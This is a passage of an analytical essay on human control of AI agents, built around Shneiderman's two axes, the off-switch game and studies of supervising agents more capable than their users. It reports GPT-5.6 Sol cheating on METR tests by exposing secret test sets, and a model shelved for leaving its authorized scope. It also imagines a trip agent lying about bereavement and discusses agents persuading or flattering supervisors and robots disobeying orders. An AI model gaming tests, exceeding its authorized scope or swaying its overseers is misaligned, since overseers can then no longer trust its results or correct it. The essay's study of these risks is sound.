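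People can also feel less in control when a machine takes over whole steps. Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bruno Berberian and his co-authors had people steer a simulated aircraft away from a collision. The team first automated the decision about which way to turn, then also the entry of the command, and finally the button press that carried it out. Participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre with each addition. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reports that they also perceived a longer gap between the command and its result, which researchers treat as an indirect sign that people feel less like the cause. The trip agent is more like this aircraft than the joystick, because the traveller has nothing to do while it works.

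People also value making some decisions themselves, so a better outcome does not always make up for losing the decision. In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap and co-authors described human and algorithmic advisers for choices about money or romance. The advisers differed in the benefits they offered and in how much say they left people. Both factors affected which advisers people accepted, and their relative importance depended on the context.

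### A camera, an elevator and the trip agent

Shneiderman's vertical axis treats human control as one amount. The four forms of control show what a person keeps and what she gives up:

| | Phone camera | Elevator | Trip agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The user frames the picture and chooses the moment | The passenger presses a floor button | The traveller types one sentence that leaves most choices open |
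| Directing the steps | She can set the flash or tap to focus | Almost none, except for firefighters and movers with an override | She can edit the plan, if the agent shows her one |
| Judging the result | She sees it on the screen before and after | She sees which floor she is on | She sees the itinerary, but may not see what the agent ruled out or spent |
| Stopping or undoing | She can delete the picture and take another | She can press a different button | She can stop the agent, but not always reverse a purchase |

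The elevator is the most instructive example. It is highly automated and passengers direct almost none of its steps, yet few feel that it has taken control away from them. They don't need to direct the steps because the other three forms of control are so strong. A floor number fully specifies the goal, anyone can tell whether the elevator has reached it, and going to the wrong floor wastes only a minute.

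The trip agent takes over just as many of the steps, but the other forms of control are much weaker. "Fix the trip" is not a complete goal, a bad itinerary can look like a good one, and the airline may not refund a booking. Giving the traveller more say over individual steps would help a little, but stating the latest acceptable arrival time, seeing the alternatives and buying a refundable ticket would help her more.

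The third step of Shneiderman's argument is weakest here, because cameras and elevators combine automation with control under conditions that many consequential systems lack. He seems aware of this limitation. In the 2020 paper, he wrote that the self-driving cars of the day were highly automated but gave people inadequate control, and he set 2040 as a target for cars that have both. Two years later, in the article from The Next Web, he called finding the right design principles "the current grand challenge", especially in transport and medical care. Combining high automation with high human control is therefore a goal for these systems, and his examples do not yet show that designers can reach it.

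The claim that designers should seek both high automation and high human control has better support, but mostly from common sense. Shneiderman cites successful products but reports no experiment comparing designs from different quadrants. Elevators and automatic transmissions may be reliable as much because engineers refined them over decades as because they give people control. Still, in a complex task that nobody fully understands, someone will eventually have to correct the machine, so it makes sense to give that person the means to do it.

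### Objections and attempts at measurement

The human factors community, which had studied these problems for forty years, welcomed Shneiderman's book. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) calls him a "kindred spirit". The reviewer mildly criticized the book for being too long, citing too little recent human factors research, and including some later chapters, such as those on accident investigation, that have little to do with AI in particular.

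None of these is about the two axes. But the review restates the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. On that reading, the need for control limits how far designers should automate, so at some point they do have to choose between more automation and more control.

*You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) argues that it may be dangerous to let people control an AI model without a proper understanding of how it works. For example, a traveller who turns up a setting called "flexibility", hoping for more flights to choose from, may have given her agent permission to change the date of her meeting. Shneiderman could agree, since he wants designs to be comprehensible and predictable as well as controllable. But then adding settings to a highly capable agent won't combine high automation with high human control unless someone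 first makes those settings understandable.

Liu and Xu (2025) try to define control more exactly in *Human-controllable AI*, using the idea of "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons. People have this control if they can understand how a system makes decisions, intervene effectively and answer for the result, even if they don't operate it constantly. In their scheme, an AI system can decide alone in routine, low-risk work, may propose decisions under human supervision at moderate risk, and should only support a human decision-maker at high risk. Liu and Xu share Shneiderman's aims, but they reduce the automation of a decision as its stakes rise.

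Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, divide a shared task into input (what the person and the machine know about the situation), reference (what each is aiming for) and output (what they do). This helps to locate the trip agent's weaknesses. If it doesn't know about the traveller's voucher, it has an input problem. If it aims for a low price when she wants to arrive rested, it has a reference problem, which a better stop button won't fix. Schrills and Franke say it is still unclear whether their three qualities are independent of one another and how to measure them reliably.

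In 2020, Shneiderman called for objective measures of control and autonomy. The closest attempts measure something slightly different. Ueda and colleagues varied automation precisely, but measured how much control people felt they had. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* reports an experiment in which 750 people played a game with partly automated tasks. It examined how accurate the automation was and how easily people could correct its results by hand. When correction was easy, people were just as satisfied even when the automation was very inaccurate.

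This is good evidence that being able to correct mistakes is valuable in its own right. But accuracy measures how well automation works rather than how much of the task it does, and people can be satisfied without being in control. *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*, a textbook chapter, adds that the task used a simulated crane, so players could presumably see when the automation had missed. The traveller often can't see such mistakes.

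Anthropic's figures on Claude Code don't settle the question either. Experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more often. This could look like a move toward high automation with high human control, but an interruption shows only that a user tried to exert control.

No study seems to have scored real products on both automation and control. For the trip agent, a researcher could measure automation by the share of decisions the agent makes without the user. To measure control, the researcher could have travellers with different priorities use the agent to deal with the same cancelled flight, then record how often they get the trip they would have chosen and how much effort it takes them. An agent that books the cheapest fare for everyone would score high on automation and low on control, even if most of its users felt satisfied.

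### Supertools and hammers

Shneiderman calls a system with high automation and high human control a "supertool". His examples include a music recommender with sliders that let listeners adjust its suggestions. In March 2026, he applied the idea to AI agents in his CHIIR keynote. He describes the talk and the correspondence around it in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), which he sent to his online discussion group.

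In the talk, Shneiderman responded to researchers who expect agents to change how people search for information. One of them, Ryen White, had written that agents would spare users from having to break a large task into smaller ones. Shneiderman proposed that users should still start with a request in ordinary language. A control panel should then appear, with buttons, menus, check boxes and sliders for the choices they had not mentioned. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

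The panel works because people recognize an option more easily than they recall it. Shneiderman says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so never request. He modelled his proposal on booking websites for airlines, hotels and restaurants, which show people what they can choose.

He also wants the interface to stop implying that the system is a person. He thinks it is a mistake for generative AI systems to call themselves "I", according to PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society*, the minutes of an earlier lecture.

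The traveller would probably benefit from a panel that appears after she types "fix the trip" and shows the latest arrival time, the maximum extra fare, whether to buy only refundable tickets and whether to use her vouchers. She would no longer have to think of everything herself, and she would have more control over the goal, where the trip agent is weakest.

Some evidence suggests that people like this kind of help. In his 2018 talk *Agency+Automation*, Jeffrey Heer described people using Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool. They appreciated suggestions after they had started something themselves, but they did not always act on unprompted ones and often preferred to keep the initiative. Shneiderman's panel fits this preference because the user starts the exchange.

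A panel can show only the choices that its designer or the AI has thought of, though, and it helps less with the dozens of steps that follow. White said after the conference that he found questions of control especially interesting because AI systems are beginning to handle long, complex tasks. Shneiderman expects his interface to encourage people to take on more ambitious work, but the note proposes a design and reports no test of it.

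Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, had himself criticized the phrase "human-AI collaboration", but he partly disagreed with Shneiderman. Shneiderman had written to him that only people have goals and intentions, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah accepted this as a description of AI but thought it might understate what is at stake in practice. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he replied, and it does not weaken their motivation to learn or make it harder to tell who deserves credit and blame. He thought AI systems do all of this because people deploy them as if they had agency, although they have none.

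Shah said the word "supertool" captured his point well and that he wished he had used it. But his answer exposes an assumption behind the two axes, that the person's goals and judgment stay her own while the machine does more of the work. An autofocus camera does little to change its user's idea of a good picture, but an agent that describes the available flights also affects what the traveller thinks is possible, what she wants and whether she is pleased with what she gets. Even if she chose every setting on the panel herself, she could still be choosing based on what the agent had led her to believe.

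Shneiderman's own note cites evidence for this concern from a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on AI systems that flatter their users. People who received flattering answers still made their own decisions, but they became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. Yet they rated those answers as higher in quality.

Shah suggested holding a design competition next, to see who could build a useful search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. The judges would have to test what people had understood instead of asking which interface they liked, because Cheng's participants preferred the system that flattered them.

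## Which assumptions fail when an agent is more capable than its user?

Shah's worry that AI systems change what their users believe would hardly apply to an autopilot. Agents' greater ability doesn't explain this difference, because people could already supervise autopilots that outperformed them at their own function. At cruising height, aviation authorities let aircraft fly 1,000 feet above one another only if they have automatic altitude control, because it holds an altitude more steadily than a pilot can.

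A pilot can supervise an autopilot that flies more steadily than she does because an altimeter shows her whether it is at the right height. She needs a way to check the machine, but she doesn't have to outperform it. Older automation was easier to check because it was narrow and did not make open-ended plans. An autopilot follows the route the crew has entered, and it can't take actions unrelated to flying the aircraft or give the crew arguments for or against the route.

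Designers who put a person in charge of such a machine could usually assume five things:

1. The user can do the task and take over.
2. The user can judge the result.
3. The work runs at a pace the user can follow.
4. The system stays within its function.
5. The system does not sway the user's judgment.

None of these five assumptions was entirely safe before, since pilots' skill and attention fade too. General-purpose agents make all five less safe, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

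### Taking over work you can't do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached "verified success" 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. A session counted as a verified success if an AI model judged from the transcript that the user had achieved her aim and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Many of the people in other jobs were probably supervising work they could not have done by hand.

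Knowing the subject made more difference than being a programmer. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task in hand on a five-point scale:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

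One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python. She can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and she notices the unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong.

She is also the best counterexample to the idea that a supervisor must be able to do the work. She couldn't write the script, but she can explain what is wrong with it, so she takes over by redirecting the agent. However, if the script breaks when Claude is unavailable, she can't repair it.

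The figures probably overstate the effect of expertise. Claude rated both the users and the outcomes from the same transcripts, and it rated users higher if they gave precise directions, asked for sensible checks and corrected the agent more than it corrected them. A user could therefore look expert because the session was going well. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code, and the silent defects in the Python experiment showed how much can be wrong with code that passes its tests.

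The traveller is an expert on her own trip but a novice in fare rules. She can redirect an agent that books her to arrive after the meeting, but if it misreads the rule on changing the return half of her ticket, she probably won't know to redirect it.

### Judging work that is better than your own

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

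That second average hides a split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows both patterns with equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
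|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, supervisors become less useful as the AI becomes more capable than they are.

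Most of those systems predate generative AI, so the experiments are partly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

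The newer review also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although this comparison can't show what caused the improvement. A traveller would divide the work this way if she let the agent handle the fare rules and decided herself when to leave.

The most hopeful reply is that people can learn to judge AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the original review and found that most studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions had turned out. In studies that provided both feedback and AI explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. In studies that provided explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback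 may not be the cause, but the Python programmers also caught more defects after the researchers had shown them their results. Such feedback may not always be available, since the traveller may never find out that there was a better flight.

These experiments mostly score accuracy, speed or quality by a measure the researchers chose. An agent may be better than the traveller at comparing fares, but only she can tell it that she would rather miss the first hour of the meeting than get up at four. She remains the authority on her own preferences, so the losses in the meta-analyses apply mainly to her supervision of technical work, such as comparing fares.

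Looking things up may not help users much when they judge technical work. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from an old GPT-4 model in fields they did not know well. They knew the model was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a second study, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

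Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that this was probably partly because participants had some knowledge that the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, though the traveller will probably keep it for facts about their own life.

### Keeping up with the work

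The best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the agent to complete half the time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few minutes, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent can run.

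METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon, possibly falling to four in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results were mostly within the earlier margins of error. The latest update appeared on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that the update puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

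An agent with a 50% horizon of one week fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a user cannot hand over just any week of work and expect it back finished. METR's original tasks were all in software and research, and tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than ordinary work. According to Faisal, models still fall short of people on tasks that require judgment. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

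OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are much lower. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its coding agents independently completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as models improved. If they now give agents harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

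The same data offer more direct evidence on pace. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

Counting agent hours overstates the burden of checking, though, because some hours produce little to check. An agent that watches a training run all night may have only one line to report. Automation that acts faster than its user can follow is also not new. Anti-lock brakes pulse too fast for a driver to follow, and drivers accept this because they only have to judge whether the car is stopping.

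The assumption that the agent works at a human pace matters when the user is supposed to judge the steps, or when a step is hard to reverse. If the agent needs three minutes to replace the flight, cancel the hotel and write to the colleagues, the traveller's right to interrupt does little good unless the agent has to pause before important steps. Pauses work however fast the agent is, but each one takes up some of her time. As agents do more work per hour, she will have to spend more time on pauses or let more steps go unchecked.

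### Staying within its function

An autopilot stays within its function because it can't do anything else. An agent with a browser, a payment card and an e-mail account has to work out which uses of them its user has authorized.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which, Reuters reported, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

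An evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model better illustrates what leaving the scope can look like. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, so the post is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

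METR thinks that cheating rates also depend on the prompts in the test software, and an agent booking flights has no secret tests to uncover. The traveller's agent may therefore behave much better than these examples suggest. But if an airline waives its change fee for bereaved passengers, an agent that has to keep the cost down could falsely claim that the traveller is bereaved.

The strongest reason not to worry is that engineers can enforce limits outside the model. An agent can't overspend on a card with a $400 limit, however it interprets its instructions. But a card limit won't stop it from ticking a box to confirm something false, and GPT-5.6 Sol was working inside software that its testers had built to keep the answers hidden. Limits also restrict the broad access that makes a general-purpose agent useful, so every limit that makes it safer rules out some task its user might want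 done.

### An agent that can persuade its supervisor

Unlike an altimeter, an agent explains its choices, and current models are very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

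AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. In a test with real money, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

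Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, though both moved opinions by almost 10 points. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

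This is worrying for approval requests, because a long, confident list of reasons for a flight could persuade the traveller whether or not the reasons are true. The effects fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people surveyed again after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a traveller who presses "buy" a minute after reading the list.

Even so, the experiments do not show that agents sway their supervisors. The researchers told the models to persuade paid volunteers on questions of public policy, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. By contrast, a traveller glancing at a fare has a personal stake in the answer and may know more about it than the agent does. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with participants who already knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possible danger of AI influencing the people who audit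 it, but none of their four studies tested this.

Flattery may be the more likely route, since Cheng's participants became more convinced that they were right even though no one had told the system to persuade them. In either case, the user loses a judgment formed independently of the agent, which the other four assumptions depend on.

### Should a more capable agent obey?

If an agent is better than its user at choosing what is good for her, it isn't obvious that it should do as she says. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot aims only to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero, and the value of the action may be positive or negative.

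If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than its other choices, because it loses nothing on good actions and avoids the harm from bad ones. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The robot still has good reason to avoid being switched off by a bolt of lightning, which would stop good and bad actions alike.

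The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the person being good at telling the two kinds of action apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, the toddler doesn't understand driving, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

A calculation shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the trip agent finds a flight that is worth +10 to the traveller with a probability of 0.8, and −10 otherwise. Buying it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the agent defers to her and she makes the wrong decision at a rate of *e*, whether the flight is good or bad, the average is:

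0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 10 = 8 − 10*e*

Deferring beats acting when 8 − 10*e* is more than 6, so *e* has to be below 0.2. The first row below shows this case, and the others change the agent's confidence and the harm from a bad flight:

| Probability that the flight is good | Value of a bad flight | Acting | Deferring | Deferring wins if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −10 | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 0.2 |
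| 0.99 | −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9*e* | 0.34 |

When the gain and the loss are equal, the limit is the agent's chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, the traveller is worth consulting only if she is right more than 99 times in 100, and hardly anyone is that reliable. The last row shows that high stakes can outweigh high confidence, much as they raised the threshold for acting in Horvitz's rule. If a bad flight would do fifty times as much harm as a good one does good, the agent should still ask even if she is wrong a third of the time.

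People also make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. With the most effective approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers refused about 14% of legitimate requests and approved about 24% of unsafe ones. If the traveller made mistakes at those rates, deferring would be worth about 6.4 in the first case, slightly more than acting, and about 8.5 in the second, clearly less than acting. Nearly all of the loss in the second case comes from refusing good flights. A user who approves everything does no harm by this calculation, because the agent does what it would have done without asking.

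*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument from a single decision to a series of orders. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does whatever seems best for her. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, and the robot's model of her is correct, the second robot does better on average. As it learns, it eventually follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

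One reply is that the 0.99 in the table is the agent's own estimate and may be wrong. Suppose the true figure is 0.8 and the traveller errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it buys the ticket. In fact, acting is worth 6 and deferring 7. Overconfidence therefore leads the agent to act when it should ask.

Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own result. In their simulations, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the trip agent's model leaves out how much the traveller values sleep, it may treat her choices of expensive midday flights as mistakes and correct them. Including irrelevant considerations in the model is much safer, because the robot then obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys.

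Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have followed a person's first order if left to itself. A robot that learns by their preferred method should almost always follow a first order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that robots should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. They tested this on simulated people with ten possible actions, a much simpler setting than a real workplace such as an airport.

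An agent that knows too little about what its user wants can't choose useful actions to propose, so a designer can't avoid the problem by making the agent unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from this uncertainty grows with the number of actions available, and a general-purpose agent has many. Later papers have relaxed some of the game's other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who, like the traveller, can't observe everything.

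People may also value deciding for themselves, but in both models their decisions matter only as information about which action is best. If making the choice is itself worth 1 to the traveller, the limit on her error rate at 99% confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Schaap's experiments on advisers suggest that this value is often above zero. Nobody has a good way to measure it, and it surely varies from one decision to another. The same traveller may insist on choosing her own flight but gladly leave the hotel's cancellation terms to the agent.

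### Nielsen's lions

Usability expert Jakob Nielsen thinks people can stay in control of machines that surpass them at everything, which he expects around 2030 (Nielsen, 2026, *UX Roundup*). He notes that lion tamers use their greater intelligence to control animals that could eat them. He accepts that people won't have that advantage over a superintelligence, but he thinks it will still do what they tell it to do. Evolution gave people and lions the drive to dominate, survive and reproduce, and he argues that AI systems lack these desires because they did not evolve.

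In Nielsen's view, people keep agency, by which he means deciding what AI should do, and the ability to persuade others in person. He used to include judgment, the ability to guide AI's work and pick the best results, but now expects AI to be better than people at this within a few years.

A machine without desires won't necessarily do as it is told. The off-switch paper repeats Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with no wish to survive may still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail at its task. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had no evolved desire for secret test answers either, but it went outside the rules because doing so could improve its score.

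Nielsen's division of roles also leaves people with less control than it seems to. In terms of the four forms of control, people would still set the goal, but AI would judge the result. A traveller who can't tell whether the agent has done what she asked can't know that she is still in charge. No human factors researcher appears to have answered Nielsen directly, but Bainbridge's "impossible task", in which operators must check decisions that a computer makes better than they do, already provides an objection. Nielsen could reply that a superintelligence with no aims of its own doesn't need checking, but then human control would depend entirely on his claim about desires.

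Nielsen's other predictions are harder to assess. OpenAI's research staff still think they pick promising directions better than its agents do, although one of them was not at all sure this would last. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversation, so they can't refute Nielsen's claim that persuasion depends on physical presence, but they cite studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages.

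Pessimistic predictions also go beyond the evidence. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, AI beat people at particular tasks, sometimes by modest margins. Nobody has measured how well people supervise a system that is better than they are at everything, because no such system is available to test. The loss from adding a person might grow as the gap in ability widens, or it might level off. Forecasts of agents that do months of work unaided extend METR's trend beyond the tasks anyone has measured. The persuasion experiments showed that models can persuade people when prompted to, but not that a very capable agent would try to talk its supervisor out of intervening without such a prompt.

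The off-switch results differ in that they are proofs and hold at any level of ability. But they apply only to an agent that infers what its user wants and has no other goal. Developers train language models on text and human feedback, and no one has proved that this produces such an agent.
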